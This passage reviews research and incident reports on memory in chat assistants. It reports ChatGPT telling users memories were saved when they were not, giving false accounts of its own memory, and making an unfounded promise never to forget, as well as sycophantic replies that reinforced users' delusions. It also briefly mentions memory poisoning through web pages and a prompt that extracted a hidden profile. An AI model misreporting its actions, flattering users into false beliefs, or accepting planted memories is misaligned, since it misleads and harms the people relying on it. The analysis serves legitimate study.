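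All 40 people in the campus interviews wanted more control over memory. This isn't very informative, because the interviewers explained how memory works just before asking what people expected of it. Few people turn down more control when they don't have to give anything up for it. Later studies asked about particular controls, and people disagreed about them.

One of the companion users wanted the chatbot to ask before it used a memory, but she was content for it to remember "some things" in the meantime without her approval. Three others wanted a list they could inspect, correct or delete from. Guo and colleagues point out that a product could offer both, and that nobody in their interviews objected to being asked. They also note that a question like "Shall I take your chest pains into account?" reveals the chest pains to anyone looking at the screen, so the question would have to be vaguer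 than the memory.

In the 2025 interviews, some people wanted to decide what goes into memory, either beforehand or once the assistant has drafted an entry. One wanted a warning only when new information was about to replace old, with a chance to accept or refuse the change. This is a sensible compromise because it would produce far fewer questions than a prompt for every fact, and users could still refuse a change that would make a correct entry wrong.

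The disabled participants were less enthusiastic about prompts. The interviewer described a control on each message for whether the assistant should remember it, and four of the eight people who discussed the idea turned it down. The person with the caregivers said that nobody can tell in advance when a fact will matter. Another said they wouldn't notice the control, a third was happy with things as they were, and a fourth didn't want the assistant to remember them at all. But all five people who discussed a visible record of what the assistant stores, or of where it got a fact, liked the idea. One said they might share more if they could see what the assistant would save.

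One participant, who was using a sibling's paid account at the time, said, "The only thing I want control over is who can access my ChatGPT account." They didn't care about prompts or lists, and were happy for ChatGPT to remember everything as long as nobody else could get in.

Much of the disagreement comes from people worrying about different things. Taheri and colleagues found that six of their 12 participants thought mainly of the assistant when deciding what to disclose, and spoke freely because they didn't expect it to judge them. Three thought mainly of the company and disclosed less than they would to a person they trusted. A password protects against a nosy relative but not against the company. An editable list lets users remove a wrong or embarrassing entry, but those who distrust the company have no reason to believe the list is complete. One of the three wanted the assistant to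 process data on their own device, the only request here that would directly address distrust of the company.

In four of these studies, someone asked for memories that expire. A companion user said of a passing mood that "one week is enough". One of Taheri and colleagues' participants wanted an assistant to forget a project once it was over, and one of Monteiro and colleagues' participants wanted the same for information that only matters in a single chat. A participant in the 2025 interviews asked for timed deletion. The big assistants offer little like this. The closest feature is Google's automatic deletion of old Gemini activity, and its shortest period is three months. With an expiry date, the assistant could use the entry about chest pains for a week of meal plans and then delete it, without the user having to remember that it exists.

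### What people do about it

None of these studies recorded what people do with memory controls in their own accounts over time. The campus interviews measured awareness and whether people had ever opened the list. The rest mostly collected opinions, reactions to something the researchers showed or proposed, and accounts of past behaviour. People forget what they've done, and in an interview about privacy they may make themselves sound more careful than they are.

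Most of the 40 people who wanted more control hadn't known the page existed, so the fact that only five had opened it doesn't show that the others didn't mean what they said. Better evidence of a gap between wishes and behaviour comes from one person in the 2025 interviews, who had turned memory on and "never opened the management interface". The same person complained that ChatGPT shows when it has updated a memory but not which memories it uses. They had apparently noticed the write notifications but still hadn't opened the list.

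People report taking precautions, mostly before sending a message. They leave out names, bank details and unpublished work, or use a false name with a companion chatbot. One person told Zhang and colleagues that they delete identifying details from a text before pasting it in. These precautions may be popular because they don't require users to trust the company or find a settings page. They also make the answers worse whenever the missing detail mattered.

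A few people go much further. The participant with the caregivers uses one assistant for business and another for personal life, because separating the two kinds of information once they have mixed is harder than explaining something twice. Another uses ChatGPT without an account, so that it can't build a profile of them, and explains their needs again in every session. Taheri and colleagues note that it is mainly people with technical skill who do this sort of work. One of the most skilled participants complained that the memory settings were "quite buried" and wanted a single button in each chat.

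Companies can count how many people open the memory page, what they delete, and how often they refuse a prompt, but little of this data is public. The closest evidence is OpenAI's figure for ChatGPT's Health feature, where most users had chosen to let ChatGPT read their connected medical records without asking each time. This suggests that many people will switch off a repeated question even about their health. But the choice was about reading records they had already connected, not about saving new memories, and people who connect their medical records to a chatbot are probably less worried than most about what it remembers.

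## Experiments with memory that users can see and edit

Interviews can't show whether people would correct a false memory if an assistant pointed it out to them. Several research teams have therefore built their own assistants, or add-ons for existing ones, and observed how people use them. These experiments are small, and most lasted between an hour and three weeks.

### A display after every message

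The team behind the campus interviews, Zhang and colleagues, built a browser plug-in called MemoAnalyzer. It shows users what a language model could work out about them:

1. When the user sends a message, the plug-in gives GPT-4o the user's messages from the current conversation and all saved memories. It asks for every piece of sensitive personal information that GPT-4o can infer, along with its type, GPT-4o's confidence, and the words it relied on.
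2. A panel beside the chat lists the results as coloured blocks. The colours run from blue for the least sensitive types of information to red for the most sensitive, based on people's ratings of each type. The less confident GPT-4o is, the more transparent the block.
3. If the user clicks a block, the panel shows the messages and memories behind it, with the telling words in yellow.
4. The user can rewrite an old message, or rewrite or delete a memory. The plug-in replaces the stored text, and the inferred item changes or disappears.

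Suppose someone tells an assistant that they value their free time, later complains about work, and then asks for business ideas. None of these remarks is very sensitive, but together they suggest that the person may be about to quit. MemoAnalyzer can show this inference even if no saved memory states it. The experiment therefore tests a broader warning than a "Memory updated" label, which appears only when the assistant stores something.

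Zhang and colleagues recruited 36 people, aged 24 on average, through a university campus. Over five days, each person used three systems: MemoAnalyzer, the researchers' imitation of ChatGPT's memory with a page listing the saved entries, and a "manual" system with no memory. The model in the manual system had no access to earlier messages, even from the same conversation, so people had to paste in any information needed for a reply. The researchers meant this to resemble a temporary chat, but in a real temporary chat the model has access to earlier messages from that chat. Unsurprisingly, people found MemoAnalyzer less work than the manual system.

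Sessions took 460 seconds on average with MemoAnalyzer, 426 with the imitation of ChatGPT and 463 with the manual system. People spent 30 seconds managing private information with MemoAnalyzer and 24 with the imitation. Total times didn't differ significantly except on the first day, when the manual system was slower than the other two, so Zhang and colleagues call the speeds comparable.

However, the lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that the two were equally fast, and the figures for spread are confusing. The paper gives standard deviations of 59 and 51 seconds for the total times with MemoAnalyzer and the imitation. If these describe the variation between 36 people, a gap of 34 seconds would probably have been significant. If they are standard errors, which the paper's graph of the same data uses, the times varied so much that the study could have missed a slowdown of a minute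 or more.

Either way, six extra seconds on privacy is a small burden. The 24 seconds are more surprising, because few people in the campus interviews had ever opened ChatGPT's memory page. The researchers asked participants about memory controls after the first day, which probably made them use the controls more than they would have at home.

### Fewer private facts, but weaker statistics

After the fifth day, Zhang and colleagues took the messages and memories of 25 participants and had three models list the private facts they could infer. GPT-4o inferred 22 percent fewer of these facts with MemoAnalyzer than with the imitation of ChatGPT, and 5 percent fewer than with the manual system.

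The paper overstates how strong this evidence is. For each model, it reports an F value, which compares the differences between the systems with the random variation in the data. The p value is the probability of an F at least this large if the systems were equal. With the 2 and 48 degrees of freedom here, p equals (1 + F/24)<sup>−24</sup>, so readers can check it with a pocket calculator.

| Model looking for private facts | F | p in the paper | p from the formula |
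|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.35 | below 0.01 | 0.018 |
| Qwen-72B | 4.45 | below 0.01 | 0.017 |
| Qwen-7B | 2.67 | below 0.05 | 0.080 |

The results for the two stronger models are still statistically significant at the usual threshold of 0.05, but not at the stricter one the paper claims. The result for Qwen-7B is not significant at 0.05.

The study's design is a bigger problem than its arithmetic, because participants had little personal information to protect. They worked on assigned tasks based on conversations other people had shared online, and the researchers told them to disguise their personal details before typing them. We therefore can't tell how they would have treated a line about their own chest pains.

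The test also favours MemoAnalyzer. GPT-4o highlighted the revealing text and participants mostly edited what was highlighted, so it is unsurprising that GPT-4o then found less to infer. The similar result from Qwen-72B is more convincing because that model had no part in the highlighting. But Zhang and colleagues didn't measure whether the assistant's answers got worse after the edits, so deleting everything would have counted as a complete success.

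Participants made more revisions with MemoAnalyzer than with the imitation, but the count for MemoAnalyzer includes edits to old messages, while the count for the imitation covers only deleted memories. The difference is therefore weak evidence for showing people their memories. Everyone also used both systems, so using one affected how they used the other. One participant reported applying the same privacy strategy in the imitation as in MemoAnalyzer, which would make the difference between the systems look smaller than it is.

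The best support for the display comes from the participants' comments. Twenty-nine of the 36 said the notifications made them more aware of private information, and one said brighter colours caught their attention more easily. These comments suggest that paid participants will look at such a display for five days, but they don't show whether people would do so for longer or without pay.

### Visible memory and people's comfort

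In a pilot study, Yan, Fischer and Clos found that showing people what a chatbot remembers did not put them off. The study, *Remembering Things Makes Chatbots Sound Smarter, but Less Trustworthy*, appeared in 2025 in conference proceedings from the computing society ACM. The researchers gave a chatbot a memory that stores facts as a network, which users can inspect as a diagram. They asked people how likeable, intelligent and safe the chatbot seemed with no memory, with hidden memory and with visible memory.

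People rated the chatbot with hidden memory less favourably than the one with no memory, but ratings improved when people could see what the chatbot remembered. If this holds up, companies have a commercial reason to show memory as well as an ethical one. But Yan and colleagues describe the findings as preliminary, and people may simply have liked the diagram of the memory. A fourth version with an equally attractive diagram of something else would help to test this.

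A larger experiment found some evidence for the opposite. In *Comparing How a Chatbot References User Utterances from Previous Chatting Sessions*, Cox, Lee and Ooi (2023) had 169 people talk to a scripted chatbot about flossing once a week for three weeks. One version of the chatbot quoted people's earlier answers word for word, such as "My teeth sometimes hurt when I floss". Another paraphrased them, and a third referred to the earlier conversation only in general terms.

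People found the two versions that repeated their answers more engaging and intelligent. But those whose chatbot quoted them exactly were more concerned that it was collecting too much personal information than those whose chatbot stayed general. The evidence for this privacy concern is fairly weak, because it comes from one of six questions about privacy and its p value of 0.023 wouldn't be significant after a standard correction for multiple questions.

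These results may not conflict, because participants in the pilot could inspect the memory, while the flossing chatbot only reminded its users that it had saved what they had said.

It's also unclear whether the extra concern was a bad result. All three flossing chatbots stored the same answers, so the less worried users had the same reason for concern but had seen less evidence of the storage. A company that chose the memory design users found most comfortable might well choose one that doesn't tell them what it stores. Neither study checked whether people knew what the chatbot had stored, which matters more than how worried they were.

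### Notices without controls

In *PrivWeb*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) separated telling users about data from letting them act on it. Their experiment concerns web agents, which operate a browser for the user, not memory in chat assistants. As the agent works, the PrivWeb add-on highlights private information on the page. It hides less sensitive items from the agent by default, and it pauses the agent at highly sensitive ones until the user allows or denies access.

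Fourteen people used the full version, a version with notices but no controls, and a version with neither. They reported significantly more frustration with notices alone than with the full version. One participant found it uncomfortable to learn that the agent was about to use private information when they couldn't stop it, and said, "It's almost better not to tell me anything at all."

The researchers conclude that awareness without control is worse than no awareness, but they base this mainly on interviews. Participants' ratings don't establish it, because frustration differed significantly between notices alone and the full version, but not between notices alone and no notices. Frustration was also the only one of six workload measures to show a significant difference, so that result could be due to chance. Participants' ratings of how much control they had didn't differ significantly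 between the three versions, even though two of them had no privacy controls. Fourteen people may be too few to show such effects reliably.

Still, the finding is plausible, and Willison had a similar problem with the ChatGPT profile that he could read but not edit. A notice reading "ChatGPT now thinks you have heart trouble", with no button to remove the claim, might well be worse than no notice for an anxious person.

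The controls also made more work for users. One participant said that if they had to supervise the agent constantly, they "might as well" do it themselves. This is the usual objection to approval prompts, and other researchers have responded by looking for a way to ask for approval less often.

### Rules that users set in advance

Xu and colleagues built a working tool called FENCE, based on their 15 kinds of information that people wanted forgotten. As an alternative to constant notices and silent storage, it lets users decide once which kinds of information to keep out of memory, then applies that decision to every later conversation.

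All 15 protected categories are on by default, and users can switch off any they want the assistant to remember. A small language model checks each message. If it finds a protected category, FENCE keeps the whole conversation out of memory and deletes it after 24 hours, unless the user chooses a longer period. A banner above the message box names the category and explains what will happen. The user can keep the conversation in the history but out of memory, or treat it as an ordinary chat that may feed into memory.

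With FENCE, the message about vegetarian dinners and chest pains would probably count as health information. The assistant could still use it to answer, but it wouldn't remember the diet or the chest pains, and the recipes would disappear the next day unless the user stepped in. One participant pointed out that a long chat may contain months of unrelated material, so excluding all of it is "not ideal". Another suggested removing only the sensitive details.

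Xu and colleagues compared FENCE with ordinary controls that let users manage memories after the assistant has stored them. Fifteen people tried both in a video call of about an hour. Each person worked with a fictional situation based on something they had once wanted an AI to forget.

The ordinary controls worked poorly. When the researchers asked the 15 participants to deal with information they didn't want remembered, only three found the memory page. Seven asked the assistant in the chat to forget the information, and two deleted the conversation. One person asked the assistant to forget a phone number, got a confirmation, and then asked for the number to check. The assistant said it didn't remember, but the number was still visible further up in the chat, and the participant said, "I don't believe it."

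| Median rating | Ordinary controls | FENCE | People who rated FENCE better, the same, worse | Corrected p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usability | 5.75 | 6.25 | 10, 2, 3 | 0.038 |
| Trust | 3 | 4 | 10, 3, 2 | 0.036 |
| Understanding of what memory does | 3.5 | 4.5 | 12, 2, 1 | 0.028 |
| Mental effort (lower is better) | 4 | 3 | 7, 6, 2 | 0.288 |

The p values are corrected for four comparisons and, unlike those for MemoAnalyzer, agree with the test statistics. FENCE didn't significantly reduce mental effort. According to the interviews, people worried less about what the assistant might remember but had to think about which categories to protect and when to make an exception.

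It's hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the rules. FENCE also had a banner that explained each decision, and the ordinary version didn't, so the banner alone could account for much of the gain in understanding. To separate the two effects, the researchers could have given the ordinary version a notice such as "Saved to memory: has chest pains", with a delete button.

The study also couldn't show what people lose by protecting so much. Xu and colleagues argue that protection didn't reduce usefulness, because participants agreed more strongly that FENCE met their requirements. But the task was to keep a particular fact out of memory, and the session ended long before anyone could miss it. The loss would appear weeks later, when the assistant no longer had the user's diet in memory and suggested a beef stew. Four participants kept protection on for all 15 categories, which would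 leave an assistant with very little personal information to remember.

### How often FENCE gets a category wrong

Xu and colleagues tested the software on 1,300 messages. Three researchers had decided which of the 15 categories applied to each message. Qwen3.5-9B, the model that FENCE uses, found 82 percent of the categories that applied, and 68 percent of its flags were correct. Gemini 3.8 Flash, a commercial model from Google, found 94 percent, and 66 percent of its flags were correct.

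Some of these mistakes are debatable. The three researchers disagreed on about 7 percent of their decisions, such as whether a severe injury at work counts as a traumatic event, and all the models did much worse on those. Missing a category also does little harm if FENCE flags another in the same message. For example, a message about a painful breakup needs to match only one of "romantic relationships" and "emotional vulnerability".

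False alarms could be more of a problem in daily use than in the test. The results imply that Qwen wrongly flags about 4.5 percent of the categories that don't apply. Roughly one category decision in ten was a real match in the test, because the researchers had filled the set with sensitive messages. If only one in a hundred were a match in ordinary use and the error rates stayed the same, about 15 percent of the flags would be right. The true figure should be higher, since a question about a spreadsheet formula is easier to recognize as not sensitive than most of the test messages, but it would very probably still be lower than in the test.

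Xu and colleagues consider false alarms the less serious error because users can put wrongly excluded information back into memory, but users can do this only while the conversation exists. By default, FENCE deletes flagged conversations after 24 hours, so someone who overlooks the banner could lose a useful chat because FENCE mistook a character in the user's novel for the user. Keeping flagged chats out of memory without deleting them would be a safer default. FENCE already has this setting, but users have to choose it for each conversation.

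### How mentioning a memory draws out more

FENCE controls what enters memory from a conversation. Memory can also change the conversation, because an assistant that brings up an old fact may prompt the user to add to it. *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin, 2026) studied this with 300 simulated users. The language model Claude Sonnet 5 played each user, using 24 attributes, such as age, income and health insurance, taken from one real respondent to a US census survey.

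Each simulated user had 80 conversations with an assistant, and software added a summary of every conversation to a record. The assistant could read the earlier summaries in one setting but not in the other. The software added summaries the same way in both settings, so any difference between the records had to come from what the simulated users and the assistant said. At the end, a model tried to infer the user's attributes from the record.

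Averaged over four assistants, the model got 59 percent of the attributes right when the assistant had used memory and 53 percent when it hadn't. (The averages give less weight to attributes that overlap, such as personal and household income.) The difference is real but modest. Most of what the record revealed would have been there even if the assistant hadn't used memory, because the system kept summaries of 80 conversations.

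The extra disclosures came only after the assistant had replied. In their opening messages, users shared specific facts equally often in both settings. With memory, 38 percent of the assistant's replies mentioned something from an earlier conversation. In one simulated exchange, a user has mentioned changing shifts. The assistant later takes this for granted, and the user confirms it and adds a new detail, which also goes into the record.

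To test whether such mentions lead to more mentions, Kaneko and colleagues continued the conversations for ten more sessions and removed every mention of some randomly chosen attributes from the assistant's replies. First disclosures of a specific value fell from 58 to 37 per thousand attributes, more than twice the drop they had predicted from a mention's effect on the user's next message alone. Mentions apparently do lead to more mentions, which prompt further disclosures.

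The simulated users had no good way to stop this. Correcting a false value meant revealing the attribute, and leaving it alone let it become established in the record. Even refusing to discuss a subject revealed something. After a refusal to talk about health insurance, for example, the model tended to guess that the user had none. The simulation didn't include a memory page, but editing one raises a similar problem. Changing "has health insurance" to "has no health insurance" tells the company something new, while deleting the line probably reveals less. Review panels should therefore make deleting at least as easy as correcting.

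Kaneko and colleagues found a simple remedy: instructing the assistant not to state, assume or ask about personal attributes unless the user raised them. This brought the share of correct guesses down to about the level without memory, while the replies stayed just as helpful and kept most of their continuity with earlier chats. But the remedy also hides the memory from the user. If the assistant never mentions a memory that someone likes heavy metal, that person has fewer chances to object. A source display might solve this by listing the memory under the reply, outside the conversation itself. Nobody seems to have tested whether such a list also prompts people to disclose more.

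### What simulated users can't show

A simulation in which a language model plays the user can show how a fact enters a memory record and resurfaces later, but it can't measure how often real people would tolerate this. The model doesn't get embarrassed when the assistant mentions its income, and it can't decide to turn memory off or stop using the product.

Kaneko and colleagues ran a pilot with eight people, who each had 30 conversations about their own lives. The assistant's access to memory switched on or off every five conversations. The researchers asked participants not to state any of eight attributes directly, and after each conversation a model tried to infer them. For all eight people, the model made more of its first correct inferences with memory on (31 in total) than with it off (7). For seven of the eight, the model correctly inferred at least one attribute that they didn't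 remember stating.

This is good evidence that the effect also occurs with real users, but eight people are too few to show how large it is. They confirmed 11 percent of the assistant's mentions while memory was on, compared with 2 percent for simulated users in a comparable simulation that blocked direct disclosures. Both real and simulated users usually let the mention pass without correcting it.

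In the flossing experiment, Cox and colleagues found no difference in the length of people's answers whether or not the chatbot repeated their earlier ones. Length is a crude measure, since a short answer like "yes, still on nights" can reveal a lot, and a scripted conversation about flossing leaves little room for unexpected answers. Still, the result suggests that reminding people of what they said before doesn't automatically make them talk more.

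### The missing comparison

None of these experiments compares the same assistant with and without write notifications over months of normal use, and no newer study seems to have done so. *MEM-STRESS* (November 2026) comes closer to everyday conditions, with a field study of a stress-management chatbot that uses data from a wearable device. One group's chatbot remembered bodily measurements and how they had changed, while the other group's didn't. People noticed the memory, found that it made the chatbot more personal, and wrote more about their bodies. But the study didn't vary whether the chatbot told people when it stored something.

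A study's length matters because people may respond very differently to the first notice and the fiftieth. MemoAnalyzer showed people a display after every message for five days, whereas ChatGPT's saved memories would produce a notice only about once in a hundred messages. People might ignore rare notices because they have forgotten what the label means, or read them because they are rare. A week-long laboratory study or an hour-long video call is too short to show which.

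A proper test would randomly assign users to get notices or not, and keep everything else the same. After three months, the researchers could test how well users know what the assistant has stored about them. They could also count the false or unwanted entries each group had removed, and check whether the users who got notices had begun to share less or had turned memory off.

Such a test would need many participants. The exports that Dash and colleagues studied contained about 32 memories per person, collected over as much as two years, and what the user had said poorly supported about 9 percent of them. At that rate, a person might get four new memories in three months, and a thousand people would get about 360 poorly supported ones. With 36 participants there would be about 13, too few to compare how often each group corrected them.

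OpenAI could run the experiment fairly easily with people who still use saved memories by hiding the "Memory updated" notice from a random half of them. It would first have to build a notice for the newer profiles before running the experiment on those.

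## Public criticism and incident reports

Outside the laboratory, most evidence about memory failures comes from users who noticed something odd and wrote about it. One reliable report can show that a failure is possible, but these reports don't show how often failures happen, because people with no complaints rarely post and people who never notice a false memory can't report it.

### The sign behind the dog

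In the spring of 2025 the software developer Willison gave ChatGPT a photo of his dog Cleo with the prompt "Dress this dog in a pelican costume". ChatGPT added the costume, but also a large blue sign reading "Half Moon Bay", the Californian town where he lives. When he asked why, ChatGPT replied that the sign suited the photo's setting and that he had mentioned being in Half Moon Bay before. It removed the sign when he told it to.

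A model's explanation of its own output is weak evidence, since the model may produce a plausible reason rather than the real one. But in this case the profile that Willison later extracted did give Half Moon Bay as his home. ChatGPT's knowledge of his location also spoiled an experiment in which he asked it to work out where someone had taken an ambiguous photo of his neighbourhood. He realised that it could tell from earlier chats where he was, and had to start again. This is more serious than an unwanted sign, because a reader of the first result would have mistaken memory for skill at reading photographs.

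At first Willison assumed that ChatGPT searched his old chats when it needed them. Rehberger's investigation suggested that it used a stored summary instead. Wyatt Walls shared a prompt that got ChatGPT to reproduce the summary by asking for all the text under four headings, word for word.

| Heading | Some of what Willison found there |
|---|---|
| Assistant Response Preferences | Asks for personas such as a Russian-accented walrus, but still expects practical answers |
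| Notable Past Conversation Topic Highlights | Databases and programming languages; the carbon footprint of AI and of orchestras |
| Helpful User Insights | Lives in Half Moon Bay; keen birdwatcher, especially fond of pelicans; has tested prickly pear syrup |
| User Interaction Metadata | Uses an iPhone; account is 237 weeks old; 9 of the last 121 messages were of "bad interaction quality" |

Some of the profile makes little sense without the original conversation. It mentioned orchestras because Willison had once compared the emissions from training a model with those of a symphony orchestra on tour. It also contained an impossible figure, listing him as active on two days out of the last one. But most of the profile was recognisably him, and he admitted that ChatGPT had "quite good taste" in what it kept.

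Willison therefore objected mainly to losing control over the text a model receives. Good answers depend on that text, and he had spent years learning to choose it. When OpenAI announced saved memories in February 2024, he called the design "delightfully simple" because he could read each note and delete the ones that got in the way. The 2025 profile added far more text to every new chat, and he couldn't choose any of it. He tries a lot of silly things with these models and didn't want his fondness for dogs in pelican costumes to affect his work.

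The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *What LLMs Know About Their Users*, recommended the post to his readers because he thought it illustrated how much the company, as well as the model, knows about users. Better controls over what goes into a chat would satisfy Willison but do little to limit what the company knows.

### What OpenAI has fixed since

Axios' *ChatGPT keeps having more memories of you* (2025) reported Willison's complaint that July, and OpenAI's position that users have full control. Samir Ahmed, who led the company's personalisation team, said people could delete any memory in the settings, delete the associated chat, or tell ChatGPT what to forget. This was true of saved memories, but Willison was complaining about the profile.

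In August 2025 OpenAI released project-only memory, which he had specifically asked for. It keeps what ChatGPT learns in one project out of all other chats. His example was learning woodworking from a pangolin without the pangolin appearing in other conversations. The feature works well for people who sort their conversations into projects before starting them.

The 2026 memory summary addresses more of the problems he described. He could now read an overview without a special prompt and correct the line about pelicans. According to OpenAI, he might also be able to mark an old chat as not relevant if the source display listed it under the dog picture. But ChatGPT still selects which details to use, and he would find out which ones only after it had answered. Because the summary is incomplete, he would still have to repeat the photo experiment in an unpersonalised temporary chat. OpenAI's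 help page doesn't mention the ratings of his messages.

Three weeks before his own complaint, Willison (2025) quoted Mikhail Parakhin, who used to run Microsoft's search engine Bing, on why Parakhin's team hid users' profiles from them. The team had planned to let people see and edit their profiles, but found users "ridiculously sensitive". Users would read "Has narcissistic tendencies" and protest "No I do not!", so the team "had to hide it".

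The users' reaction seems reasonable. A chat assistant has little need to diagnose anyone, and although hiding such a line spares users' feelings, the line can still affect replies. OpenAI's phrase about details "unsuitable for the summary" could cover such lines, though nothing shows that it does.

### Memories that came up uninvited

The Axios reporter asked ChatGPT for a portrait based on its stored memories and got one with a wedding ring, though the reporter was no longer married. The ring could have come from an outdated memory, but image models also add rings to people they have no information about. It is therefore weaker evidence of memory use than the sign, which named a particular small town.

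Other complaints concern accurate facts, so the users would have found no errors in a review panel. Dupré's *Was This the Moment That AI Psychosis Began?* retells several from *The Wall Street Journal*. Brian Del Rosario, a software engineer in Utah, mentioned his divorce while planning a summer trip. For weeks and months afterwards, ChatGPT steered unrelated conversations back to his marriage, and he eventually told it that he hadn't asked for its opinion "at every chance". A British immigrant to the United States kept getting recommendations for British-style pubs.

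These effects were easy to see, but Josh Joseph, a scientist quoted in Berkman Klein Center's *Your Chatbot has a Long Memory. That Isn't Always a Good Thing* (2026), describes a subtler one. Someone mentions in passing that they're stressed about money. Weeks later they ask for career advice, and the chatbot favours well-paid jobs over ones that might suit them better. Joseph offers this as an illustration and doesn't claim that it happened. Someone affected this way would probably never find out, which is why incident reports contain far more obvious effects than subtle ones like this.

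Remembered health information can also help users. Christina Wadsworth Kaplan, another personalisation lead at OpenAI, told Axios about asking ChatGPT which vaccinations to get before a trip. A nurse had suggested four, and ChatGPT suggested a fifth because of lab results that Wadsworth Kaplan had uploaded earlier. The nurse agreed. As an OpenAI manager, Wadsworth Kaplan is not a neutral source, but the nurse's agreement makes this a stronger example than most success stories.

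### Gemini's memory arrives switched on

When Google had Gemini start learning from past chats in August 2025, much of the coverage focused on the setting being on by default. BetaNews' *New Temporary Chats in Gemini stops Google remembering everything* accused the company of "sneaking in" memory behind the announcement of temporary chats. This is a little unfair, because Google's post clearly disclosed the default. Still, the post's title put temporary chats first, and most Gemini users don't read Google's blog.

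TechRadar's *Gemini is about to remember everything, unless you tell it not to* was less critical. It said that opting out took "a slight effort" and that whether the feature was exciting or unsettling depended on one's "appetite for intimacy with software". ChannelNews' *Google’s Gemini Gingerly Rolls Out Better Memory* described Google as cautious because it was starting with one model in a handful of countries.

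Comments on the technology forum Slashdot's *Google's Gemini AI Will Get More Personalized By Remembering Details Automatically* were mostly hostile. One reader called the feature spyware, and another wrote, "I just want an answer and have them forget I asked." Several expected Google to use the profiles for advertising, and a vegetarian wondered whether Gemini could at least stop the "bombardment of meat ads". Some readers were unconcerned, including one who was surprised that Google hadn't done it months earlier and another who pointed out that ChatGPT already had the same feature and an off switch.

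Hardly any of the Slashdot commenters asked for a notice or a better memory page. They objected to Google profiling them at all, or wanted Google to fix other problems first, such as Gemini's trouble with complex engineering problems. Slashdot attracts technical people who tend to criticize Google, so the thread doesn't show what most Gemini users thought.

### Memory and delusional conversations

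Roth, in The Verge article *Google's Gemini AI will get more personalized by remembering details automatically*, cited a recent *New York Times* article that linked ChatGPT's April 2025 memory upgrade to a rise in reports of "delusional" chats, in which a chatbot goes along with a user's false beliefs and strengthens them.

Dupré interviewed people who had been through this, or whose partners had. One man's wife came to believe she had discovered powerful spiritual entities inside ChatGPT. He talked to another husband in the same position, and they found that both marriages had begun to break down after the April upgrade. Chad Nicholls, a machine learning researcher, had told ChatGPT about growing up in an abusive religious community. During an obsession that lasted about six months, the chatbot took on a religious tone and kept returning to painful moments from his youth. He could find no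 explanation for this "other than the long-term memory".

Memory could plausibly make a model more likely to agree that a user has found a spirit. Quartz (2026) describes how one agreeable answer can shape later ones, even weeks afterwards and on another subject. Without memory, a new chat starts without those earlier answers, so the model may be less likely to agree.

But the timing doesn't show whether the memory upgrade caused these crises. Dupré notes that OpenAI also released a version of GPT-4o in late April 2025, within about three weeks of the upgrade, that flattered users so much that the company had to tone it down. People have had similar crises with other chatbots, including Character.ai, whose only memory feature was pinned messages when Li and colleagues examined it. Cross-chat memory therefore probably isn't necessary for such a crisis, though it may make one more likely or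 harder to escape. Some families suing OpenAI over deaths and other harm blame memory, among other features. OpenAI has since retired GPT-4o and says its newer models are less sycophantic.

OpenAI may have the data for a better test. European subscribers got the upgraded memory later than Americans, and with the setting off, so the company could check whether signs of delusional chats rose later or less in Europe.

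Google spokesperson Elijah Lawal told Roth that the company was "constantly" improving its safeguards, that learning preferences was key to a personal assistant, and that users could turn the feature off at any time. An off switch helps people who dislike being remembered. The people Dupré spoke to had found it magical, and some had felt deeply seen for the first time in their lives, so they had no reason to look for the switch. A write notification might not have helped them either, because someone who believes in a spirit inside ChatGPT could easily take "Memory updated" as a message from the spirit.

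### Notices with nothing behind them

Zaman and Hoque found that ChatGPT sometimes saved a memory without displaying a notice. Posts on OpenAI's community forum mostly describe the opposite fault. In *Memory all deleted and wiped clean with 4o launch*, a thread from May 2024, old chats still showed "Memory updated" labels, but the list of memories was empty. One person retyped about 70 entries and found the next morning that they were disappearing again.

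A poster in *ChatGPT reports updating memory but doesn’t actually do it* had this problem on an iPhone for a couple of months. Clearing all memories fixed it until new ones accumulated, which suggests that the list was full and the app didn't show a warning. The poster also complained that ChatGPT filled the space with trivial details that only made sense in the original conversation. In *ChatGPT Plus Plan Memory Issue*, someone describes wasting a couple of dozen hours uploading project information, with no warning that ChatGPT was discarding the older material. *Memory Not Updating in ChatGPT 4o* describes explicit requests to remember things that never reached the list, and a poster in *Fails to update memory even though it says it has* concluded that ChatGPT "randomly chooses" what to add.

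These users don't always distinguish the app's label from a sentence in the reply such as "I've saved that". The sentence is weak evidence of a save, because the model can write it without saving anything. The label should be more reliable, but the empty lists show that even a genuine label is no evidence that the memory still exists. A label that quoted the entry and appeared only after the software had confirmed it was stored would have saved these users a lot of time.

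Forum posts about deleted facts that return are harder to assess. In a thread headed *Critical*, one user reports that ChatGPT brought up an erased memory after they had replaced it. The deletion may have failed, or ChatGPT may have found the original remark in an old chat. The tests by Jarin and colleagues are better evidence because the researchers deleted both the saved memory and the chat it came from.

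Third parties have also used web pages and documents to plant false entries in assistants' memory. A write notification or a review panel can show the user these entries.

Users can also mistake one fault for another. In *ChatGPT Suddenly Forgot Everything*, a long thread from early 2025, many people thought their saved memories were gone. Another user explained that some models, such as o1 and o3-mini, couldn't use saved memories at all, so for some of them the list was intact and ChatGPT had only switched models. One person asked ChatGPT what had happened, and it replied that it had no lasting memory, by design, to protect privacy. Someone else in the thread had received a similar explanation and repeated it as fact. On 12 March 2025 a subscriber reported losing two years' worth of memories, although saved memories had existed for only thirteen months. That subscriber's list may well have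 been empty, but the thread doesn't show how many accounts lost data.

### Distress when memories disappear

In *Request to Restore Lost Memories*, Tuğşat Barış describes asking ChatGPT to merge all saved memories into one to make room for more. ChatGPT deleted them and saved nothing in their place. Barış lost a year of notes on training, diet and supplements, and wrote that it felt "like losing a beloved relative". OpenAI's support staff replied that they couldn't restore the memories, even from the company's temporary logs.

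Something similar happened to a developer who posted in *ChatGPT Suddenly Forgot Everything* in late March 2025. ChatGPT offered to save more than 100 memories again in better order after the user cleared them, but then couldn't save them. The details are a little uncertain because the user had ChatGPT write the account. Version history, which some paying users got in October 2025, should help with accidents like these, as would an approval prompt before a large deletion. Companies usually discuss such prompts as a way to control what gets stored, but a prompt that appeared only before large deletions would annoy almost nobody.

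The anger in these threads is also good evidence that people valued the feature. One daily user wrote that ChatGPT's knowledge of their needs was "the most valuable feature to me", and another was thinking of cancelling their subscription. A third, who called ChatGPT Richard and thought of it as a human friend, worried that Richard was gone. ChatGPT replied that it would never forget their conversations, although it had no way to ensure this. After losses in February 2025, a user wrote in *Catastrophic Failures of ChatGpt that's creating major problems for users* that "This wasn't just data" and asked for a log that users could view, edit and export.

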